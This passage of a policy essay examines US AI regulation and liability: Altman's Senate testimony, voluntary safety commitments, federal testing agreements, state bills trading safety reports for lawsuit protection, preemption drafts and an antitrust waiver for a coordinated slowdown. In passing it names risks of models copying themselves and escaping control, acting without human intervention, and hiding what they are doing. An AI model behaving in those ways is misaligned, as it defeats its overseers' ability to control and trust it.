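Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that someone in the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. He wanted to spare small companies and open-source developers, so most hiring software would presumably have needed no licence.

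The senators asked many questions about present harms. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a clone of his own voice, then listed housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn asked how OpenAI would pay musicians, Alex Padilla asked about bias in languages other than English, and Ossoff warned Altman to act early on the risks to children. Near the end, Altman said they had spent "most of the time today on current risks" and called that appropriate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks".

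The hearing is therefore poor evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects. It better supports the complaint that the remedies proposed for current products are weaker than those for future models. Altman proposed a powerful new regulator only for future models, and favoured lighter rules for current products, such as labels on AI-generated images and a right to keep one's data out of training.

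Senator Josh Hawley doubted that a new agency would work, because industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, suggesting that Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action. Altman evidently replied, "Can't people sue us?", though the transcript prints the line under Hawley's name. Altman thought people harmed by technology could already sue under other laws, and said clearer consumer-protection laws for AI would definitely be a good thing.

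Altman had been less sure earlier, when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI under current law. He began to say that this was beyond his legal expertise, then said companies should have "clear responsibility". He also told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. He told Senator Dick Durbin that a very new technology needed a new liability framework, and that users and the businesses building on a model also bore responsibility.

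Altman didn't ask for immunity in exchange for a licence in any of these answers. But he also didn't say how a new framework would divide responsibility, and it could have left developers with less responsibility than existing law does.

The other witnesses' testimony doesn't fully fit the critics' account either. Marcus wanted safety reviews before release. He objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, but he wanted to keep litigation as one tool. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency. She told Hawley that "AI is not a shield", and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible today whether or not it used an AI tool. Khan made the same point, and IBM used it partly to argue for building on existing regulators.

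Congress did not create the agency, and two years later Altman no longer seemed to want one. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before AI releases. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He argued that if rules kept American companies from building the best products, people would use someone else's. Senator Brian Schatz later asked him whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

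Cruz asked about heavy European-style approval, which is broader than a licence for a few top models. But a licence is also a form of prior approval, and Altman did not make an exception for it. If OpenAI wanted licensing mainly as protection from lawsuits, it gave up that protection easily. A more cynical reading is that it asked for licensing when regulation looked likely and stopped when it didn't. On either reading, Altman's 2025 argument was about innovation and international competition and did not rely on extinction risk.

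### What companies have promised

While Congress talked, companies and governments produced a series of voluntary arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harms it covers | If a company breaks it | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, but also bias, privacy and harm to children | No penalty stated | Described as consistent with it |
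| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Mainly risks from frontier models; also names bias and privacy | Governments signed it, so it binds no company | Refers to national legal frameworks |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models | No penalty | Mentions international agreements |
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Usually no penalty, though California law now adds one for large developers | Little on consumer or discrimination law |
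| Federal testing agreements, 2024 to 2026 | National security | No penalty announced | Not mentioned in the 2026 announcement |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capabilities | Companies can decline to take part | Cites criminal laws on hacking and fraud |

The 2023 commitments are the broadest of these on paper. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says companies should make sure AI "does not promote bias and discrimination", test for bias before major releases, and publish what they find. But where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The promise to test for bias therefore did not apply to the version of ChatGPT people were using that summer. The promise was also very hard to break, because the companies agreed only to give bias "significant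 attention" and set no level of bias that would stop a release.

At Seoul, 16 companies made more definite commitments about catastrophic risks. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

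Federal testing is narrower still. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and were later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Three more companies joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that runs the tests, had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release.

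President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026. His order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order cites existing law for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but does not address what a developer owes its customers.

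Outsiders can see little of this process. The administration finished designing the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking ability, but it would make the results hard to use in court, both for an injured person and for a company defending itself.

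"Voluntary" can also understate the pressure on companies. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it creates a lasting process for reviewing models before release. By the end of September, Meta had joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that promises independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as the United States keeping to self-regulation. On 4 December, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reported a White House announcement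 that companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor.

### Three effects on liability

Critics worry most about the political effect. A legislator who believes companies already test their models may see less need for a statute. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, which could suit a company that did not want such regulations. But the same document calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), similarly expected binding rules to follow, though not soon. It thought the commitments would provide some accountability in the meantime and perhaps a model for later rules.

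A voluntary test is most likely to replace a compulsory test for the same danger. If companies already test whether their models can help make bioweapons, a bill requiring that test looks less urgent, but a bill on biased hiring software looks as urgent as before. People worried about catastrophe therefore have the most to lose from this kind of replacement, and many of them want binding rules. The deflection argument holds only if legislators treat a catastrophe test as a reason not to legislate on discrimination or fraud.

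Voluntary tests can also matter in a negligence case, because a company can cite them to argue that it did what careful developers do. American courts generally treat industry custom as evidence, but not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

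Industry custom can also count against a company. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), another law firm note, says that taking part in the federal framework "may become an industry norm". If it does, a developer that refuses to take part and then releases a model that criminals use to shut down a hospital will have to explain why it skipped a step its competitors took. A plaintiff could also quote a company's own safety framework against it, although courts often hold that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself.

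To help show reasonable care, a safety test has to concern the harm in the case. Evidence that a chatbot cannot help make a pathogen does very little to show that its developer took reasonable care with suicidal teenagers. A thick safety report might still impress a jury, but the plaintiff's lawyer can point out that none of it deals with teenagers. Voluntary tests would be far more valuable to companies if a statute made them a defence, as some bills propose.

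A public promise can create new liability. Suppose a company, Fernleaf, sells a homework chatbot to parents and states on its sign-up page, "An outside laboratory tests every version for conversations about self-harm before we release it." No law requires Fernleaf to hire the laboratory. After a rival launches a better product, Fernleaf releases its next version without the test but leaves the page unchanged.

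Fernleaf's page now meets each part of the FTC's test for deception.

- Fernleaf's claim is misleading because it states as a fact that every version has had the test, and the current one has not.
- A reasonable parent would believe it. The sentence is specific, and parents have no way to check it. "We care deeply about safety" would be different, since courts usually treat such vague boasts as mere advertising talk.
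- The claim is material because a parent choosing between two chatbots could easily pick the one with the outside test. The FTC generally presumes that express claims like this one matter to buyers.

The FTC could act even if no child was harmed, though it usually couldn't seek fines until Fernleaf broke an order. Parents could sue under most states' consumer-protection laws, but many states would require them to show a loss such as the subscription fee. To recover for a child's injury, a family would need a negligence or product-liability claim and would have to show that the missing test would probably have made a difference.

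In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking voluntary privacy promises by telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order. It faced a large penalty only in 2019, when it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Such a case would be harder to bring over a promise about catastrophe. Suppose Fernleaf had instead promised the White House that it would never release a model above its bioweapons threshold without extra safeguards. Few parents would read that promise, and it probably wouldn't affect their choice of a homework app. Business customers or investors might have a better claim if they relied on it. A promise about future conduct is also harder to challenge than a false statement about the present, because a company can honestly change its plans. And if Fernleaf announced a weaker policy before the release,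 later buyers would struggle to argue that the old one had misled them.

Under consumer law, a specific promise about today's product exposes a company to more liability than a promise to prevent extinction. Companies therefore have some reason to make their promises vague or to make them about distant dangers. This may help explain why a company would be comfortable talking about catastrophe, although it could reduce its exposure even more by promising nothing.

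### In place of binding rules, or beside them?

In 2023 the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies while also working toward binding rules. The July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that the administration was preparing an executive order and pursuing bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies signed up in September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as an immediate step while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

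The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October is the best counter-example to the claim that talk of extinction leaves present harms to be handled by voluntary promises. He signed it two days before the Bletchley summit opened, when such talk was near its height. The order required the Labor Department to issue guidance on discrimination for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to do the same for software that screens tenants. Both departments had issued their guidance by the following May. The order also encouraged independent agencies such as the FTC and the CFPB to use their full authority against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

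The order imposed its main new duty on private AI developers in the name of national security, requiring companies training the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. For hiring and housing, officials mostly explained existing duties. The difference probably arose because discrimination law already covered a biased landlord, whereas no law required anyone to report a dangerous model, though a critic could call it unequal treatment. An executive order cannot create a new right to sue, and Congress did not pass the legislation that the White House had said it would pursue.

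President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the backing for both the reporting duty for frontier models and the federal push against AI discrimination. At the federal level, worry about catastrophe and action on present harms both grew in 2023 and shrank in 2025. If the first had been displacing the second, we would expect one to rise as the other fell.

Events in 2026 fit the critics' account better. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the June order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow AI down. Testing for dangerous capabilities returned without the earlier order's attention to bias and fraud. In the same period, the federal government opposed a binding rule on a present harm. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department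 had joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily preempt some state AI laws.

xAI had agreed to federal testing in May and signed the Joint Commitment in September. It was therefore volunteering for tests of catastrophic capabilities while asking a court to strike down a law that would have given it duties towards people whom AI systems reject. This is good evidence that a company can accept the first kind of oversight and fight the second.

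It is much weaker evidence that existential-risk framing helped xAI do so. The June order justifies voluntary testing on grounds of cybersecurity and American dominance in AI, and criticizes "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Pillsbury traces the Justice Department's intervention to an earlier executive order, issued in December 2025 against burdensome state laws, so the campaign against laws like Colorado's was under way before the testing framework existed. Voluntary testing may have made that campaign easier to defend, because officials could say somebody was already checking the models. To show that it did, critics would need to find officials or legislators who cited the tests as a reason for dropping protections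 against discrimination.

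## Bills that trade safety reports for protection from lawsuits

In February 2026, an Illinois Senate bill, SB 3444, proposed that developers who voluntarily published safety reports would not be liable to the victims of an AI catastrophe unless they had caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land described this as a notable shift for a company that until then had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

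The bill is critics' best evidence that an AI company wanted a liability shield, a legal rule that bars or limits lawsuits. Its structure also comes from the debate about catastrophe, since it protects developers only against claims over weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. But it never mentions extinction, and its threshold of 100 victims is closer to the scale of a plane crash.

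### The terms of SB 3444

The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It shields their developers from liability for "critical harm". To count, an event has to meet a test of scale and a test of cause:

- **Scale:** the model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights.
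- **Cause:** the harm comes from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To earn the protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol must describe how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses and how it protects the model from theft. On release, the developer must also publish a summary of its test results and of what it did about any risks it found.

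The bill doesn't set the thresholds. It also doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that crosses one, only to give an "illustrative summary" of what it might do. A company with a lenient protocol would get the same protection as one with a strict protocol, and would find it easier to comply. Both could redact trade secrets.

Some developers could qualify with less. A developer would need no new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill's terms for such an agreement include letting the government release some information about its evaluations. If the testing agreements OpenAI and Anthropic already had with the government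 met those terms, the agreements would have become a defence in court, even though they were voluntary and carried no penalty.

This shortcut is carelessly drafted. A developer that takes it is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that creates the shield, which also contains the exception for reckless developers. So a company could argue that its federal agreement protects it even if it was reckless. A court would probably reject that reading, because the official synopsis treats the shortcut as a substitute for the publishing requirements only.

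### 150 deaths and one death

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent, releases it in a Chicago railway station and kills 150 people. The developer had tested whether the model could help a novice make such a weapon, but with so few testers that the result meant little. It had published its protocol, followed it and posted its summary. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

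Under existing law they would have a difficult but possible case. They would need to show that a proper test would have exposed the danger and that the developer could then have prevented the attack. Foreseeability would be easy to prove, because the developer's protocol lists chemical weapons as a risk.

SB 3444 would end that case early. The attack meets the bill's criteria for scale and cause, and the developer published what it had to. Running a poor test is careless, but recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. The families could still sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have much money.

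If the attack had instead killed or seriously injured 99 people and done less than $1 billion of damage, every family could have sued the developer for negligence, so one more death or serious injury would have put the developer in a better legal position.

A high death toll alone would not protect the developer from lawsuits. Suppose hospital software built on the same model miscalculates drug doses, and 150 patients die because nurses follow its instructions. No weapon is involved, and the nurses' role in giving the drugs probably counts as meaningful human intervention, so the families could sue as they can now.

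On its ordinary reading, SB 3444 limits liability for catastrophes and leaves liability for present harms unchanged. If a teenager died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, that single death would fall far below the bill's threshold. The parents could still sue for negligence and defective design, and the company's safety reports would not give it immunity. A rejected job applicant or a defrauded customer would be in the same position.

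There may be an exception under SB 3444, which, unlike California's SB 53, does not limit the count to victims of a single incident. If the same chatbot contributed to 100 suicides or serious suicide attempts over several years, its developer might add them up and call the total a critical harm. The developer would have to argue that the chatbot acted without meaningful human intervention, and that a person who said the same things would have committed a crime. Coercing someone into suicide is a crime in Illinois. A judge might well find the argument far-fetched, since the user takes part in every conversation. Adding up harms would work better for fraud, if autonomous AI agents stole small sums from enough people to reach $1 billion.

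Illinois could not have blocked claims under federal law, and victims in other states might have been able to sue at home under their own state's law. The shield would have been most useful to developers as a model for other states to copy.

### Why a legislature might accept the exchange

A candid safety report is risky for the company that writes it. If the company admits that testers got partial help from its model in making a nerve agent, a plaintiff's lawyer will read that admission to the jury. A cautious company will therefore publish less. A legislature that fears catastrophe might reasonably bar some lawsuits in return for learning about dangers earlier.

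The threat of damages is weak against disasters that would bankrupt any company, but it should work well for losses a company could pay and would badly want to avoid. SB 3444's protection from lawsuits would start at $1 billion of damage, and the largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For harms between those figures, the bill would remove much of these developers' reason to take care.

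American law shields some other industries from liability, but it usually arranges for someone to pay the victims, as it does for vaccines and nuclear power. SB 3444 would have taken away the families' negligence claim without providing any other compensation.

### What Illinois passed

The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill's progress, lists three deadline extensions. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where it had started.

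Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, whose published summary contained no such exchange. According to Legilist's *SB 3261*, the bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". Members of the public could have reported safety incidents to the state attorney general. The bill put catastrophic risk and harm to children in the same plan, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to one must reduce attention to the other. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), it was also still in committee in mid-May, when senators gave it the same final deadline as SB 3444.

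Illinois then enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state required. Capitol News Illinois reports that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

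Legislators amended SB 315 to say that it does not give private citizens a right to sue. This is much weaker than a liability shield, though a critic might see it as one. The families in the railway station example could not sue the developer merely for skipping its annual audit, but they could still sue it for negligence. Illinois courts often accept a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so the missing audit might help the families' case, depending on how judges read the amendment.

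SB 315 also weakens the argument for trading immunity for safety reports, as SB 3444 would. Illinois obtained both reports and annual audits without giving developers immunity. The reports may still lack candour, since a company can comply with a reporting law while saying as little as possible, but annual audits address that problem more directly than immunity does.

### Shields that would reach present harms

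Two bills from 2025 come closer to what critics fear, because they would have affected people whom AI products injure now.

California's SB 813 would have let private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI models. The AI Now Institute inaccurately described this as companies certifying their own models, although companies could have chosen a lenient certifier. Under an early version of the bill, a developer could use the certificate as a defence in any lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, even one with a single victim, provided the model was certified when the harm occurred.

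The certification bill would therefore have given the developer a defence against the teenager's parents that SB 3444 did not offer. It told certifiers to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. Certifiers could have added tests of how a chatbot talks to suicidal users, but one that cared mainly about catastrophe might have made those tests easy or left them out. The developer could then have used a certificate earned largely on bioweapons tests to defend itself against a family whose child's death had nothing to do with bioweapons. Safety testing for future dangers would have lowered liability for a present one, as the deflection argument predicts.

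Even this version would have allowed discrimination claims, since a job applicant rejected because of age has not suffered a personal injury or property damage in the usual legal sense. It would generally have allowed false advertising claims too. California did not enact the bill in 2025.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covered AI products used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If a doctor followed a product's mistaken advice and injured a patient, the bill would have protected the developer from the patient's lawsuit, provided the developer had published documents about how the model was meant to behave, how well it performed and where it was known to fail. The patient could still have sued the doctor. The bill would not have protected developers who were reckless or misled their customers.

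Lummis's bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits over ordinary present harms in exchange for published documents, but it had almost nothing to do with extinction. Lummis argued that professionals should judge the tools they use and that developers need clear rules to innovate. The bill would not have helped a company sued by the teenager's parents, because the teenager used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional. Nor would it have covered ordinary hiring software. Congress took no action on it that year beyond sending it to committee.

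The RISE Act therefore gives critics good evidence that lawmakers will consider granting immunity in return for reports, but it does little to show that lawmakers must fear a catastrophe first.

### Federal rules in return for a pause on state law

A company can also reduce its duties by getting federal law to override state law, which lawyers call preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the draft's preemption provision.

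The draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also defines "independent verification organizations," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, so the plan included outside checks.

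How much the draft protects against lawsuits depends on its wording. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes it as barring state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Negligence law applies to everyone from surgeons to bus drivers, so it does not specifically regulate AI development, and the teenager's parents could probably still sue. A state law against discrimination in hiring would survive for the same reason. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter of the bill says it preserves states' ability to protect children.

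State laws about how companies build models would be at much greater risk. A law requiring developers to check training data for bias, for instance, would look like regulation of development, even though its purpose is to prevent a present harm. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Writers and artists could use such disclosures to find out whether a company had trained on their work, so losing the law would make some copyright claims harder to prove.

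The draft would probably also have suspended many state rules on catastrophic risk, such as California's requirement for safety frameworks. Its value to people worried about catastrophe would have depended on whether the federal rules were stronger than the state rules they replaced.

The bills affect different claims:

| Claim | SB 3444 | SB 813, early version | RISE Act | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
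| 150 people killed with a nerve agent | Barred unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | A certificate is a defence | Unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| A teenager's death after talking to a chatbot | Unaffected | A certificate is a defence | Unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| A patient hurt when a doctor follows AI advice | Unaffected | A certificate is a defence | Barred against the developer, but not the doctor | Probably unaffected |
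| A job applicant rejected by biased software | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Claim survives, but state rules on building models may not |

By mid-October, Obernolte and Trahan had followed the draft with another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of a confidential draft that would override some state AI laws. Under the draft, the government could block a model only when a disaster was predictable, imminent and could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's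 control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

These numbers resemble those SB 3444 uses to limit when victims may claim damages, but here they limit when the government may stop a release. A company could win a dispute with the government over releasing a model and still lose a lawsuit over harm the model caused.

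Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want more done to prevent catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that the company seemed to have put its business interests ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June.

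Hashim's complaint resembles the deflection argument in accusing a company of using its reputation for worrying about catastrophe to obtain a weak law. But that would most hurt the people exposed to the catastrophe and would hardly affect a rejected job applicant.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. The five do not include protection from lawsuits over injuries.

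### Did AI companies ask for a "liability shield" in September 2026?

By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the House Financial Services Committee, on 15 September, that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reported him as saying that the companies wanted to slow down together in return for "a waiver on liability".

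Bessent went further in a CNBC interview the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for "a liability shield". He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had called the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "low" and put it at 10% at most.

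Bessent had combined Hubinger's estimate with a proposal from Hubinger's employer. A few days before the hearing, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As one step in his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Bracken quotes Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

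The waiver concerned antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so AI companies that agree to slow the development of their models risk a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) also describes Amodei's request as one for an antitrust waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together.

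Bessent's description was partly true, since antitrust liability is a kind of liability, but it was misleading. He defended the principle that the people who create AI should be "liable for what they build and generate", which an antitrust waiver would not have changed. The waiver would have affected customers who said the agreement gave them worse products or higher prices, and competitors it shut out. The families of people killed with a nerve agent, the teenager's parents and the rejected applicant would all have kept their claims.

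Bessent's accusation fits Illinois's SB 3444 much better. OpenAI supported that bill, which would have protected it from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe. Bracken mentions this support directly after Amodei's request, which may help explain why the two were easy to confuse.

The administration's record also makes Bessent an awkward defender of liability. It had stopped pursuing cases based only on disparate impact and joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Bessent treated liability as a reason for the government not to share responsibility with the companies, which he said could slow down whenever they liked.

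### How narrow a waiver could be

The companies' request still deserves suspicion. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes the exemption companies sought as broad. Antitrust law usually lets competitors tell each other about a safety problem, such as a model that has learned to hide what it is doing. They face more legal risk when they discuss release dates or how fast to improve their products. A waiver limited to safety warnings might therefore add little, while one that covered the pace of development would let the strongest companies decide together how hard to compete.

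In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), that AI companies have warned of catastrophe and then asked for solutions that all free them from ordinary law. Her examples are immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and preemption of state laws.

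Teachout gives three explanations. Technology companies grew up under Section 230 and came to expect their own rules. People who are good at forecasting and threat modelling often know little about law. And immunity could be worth trillions of dollars, which gives investors and executives an obvious reason to want it. Only the last explanation requires any cynicism, so her account can hold even if the companies' fears are sincere.

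But her list combines requests with different histories. The campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI laws relied heavily on complaints that regulation was burdensome and would hurt innovation. A special regulator would not by itself protect anyone from a lawsuit. The request for antitrust immunity depends most directly on fear of catastrophe, because without that fear companies would have no respectable reason to slow down together.

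She is more persuasive when she argues that catastrophic risk is a reason to strengthen liability. Lawsuits helped make cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose dangers that regulators had missed. She also wants many people, including state attorneys general and private citizens, to be able to enforce the law, so that a company cannot escape it by influencing one federal agency. That is a good objection to the preemption in the House draft and in Anthropic's proposal.

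But she expects too much of investors when she says that a company that admits its product might destroy civilisation will struggle to raise money, and so will not build it. Investors have put many billions of dollars into companies whose leaders give such warnings in public. They may not believe the warnings, or they may reason that if civilisation ended, no court would be left to award damages.

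Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to Stan. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, including warnings about AI, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The consumers cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

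## Liability proposals made because of catastrophic risk

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe want companies to face more lawsuits, and since 2024 they have helped write bills to bring that about. These bills are evidence that existential-risk framing does not inherently lower liability.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, made the fullest case for using liability to reduce catastrophic risk in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Weil thinks building these models is also abnormally dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to make them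 reliably safe.

A negligence claim fails if researchers have not yet invented a precaution that would have prevented the harm. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, so it would have a reason to fund research into such precautions or delay the release.

### A disaster too large to pay for

Strict liability alone does not deter the worst disasters. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The expected harm to society is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million on average but the firm only $5 million, so the firm would not buy it.

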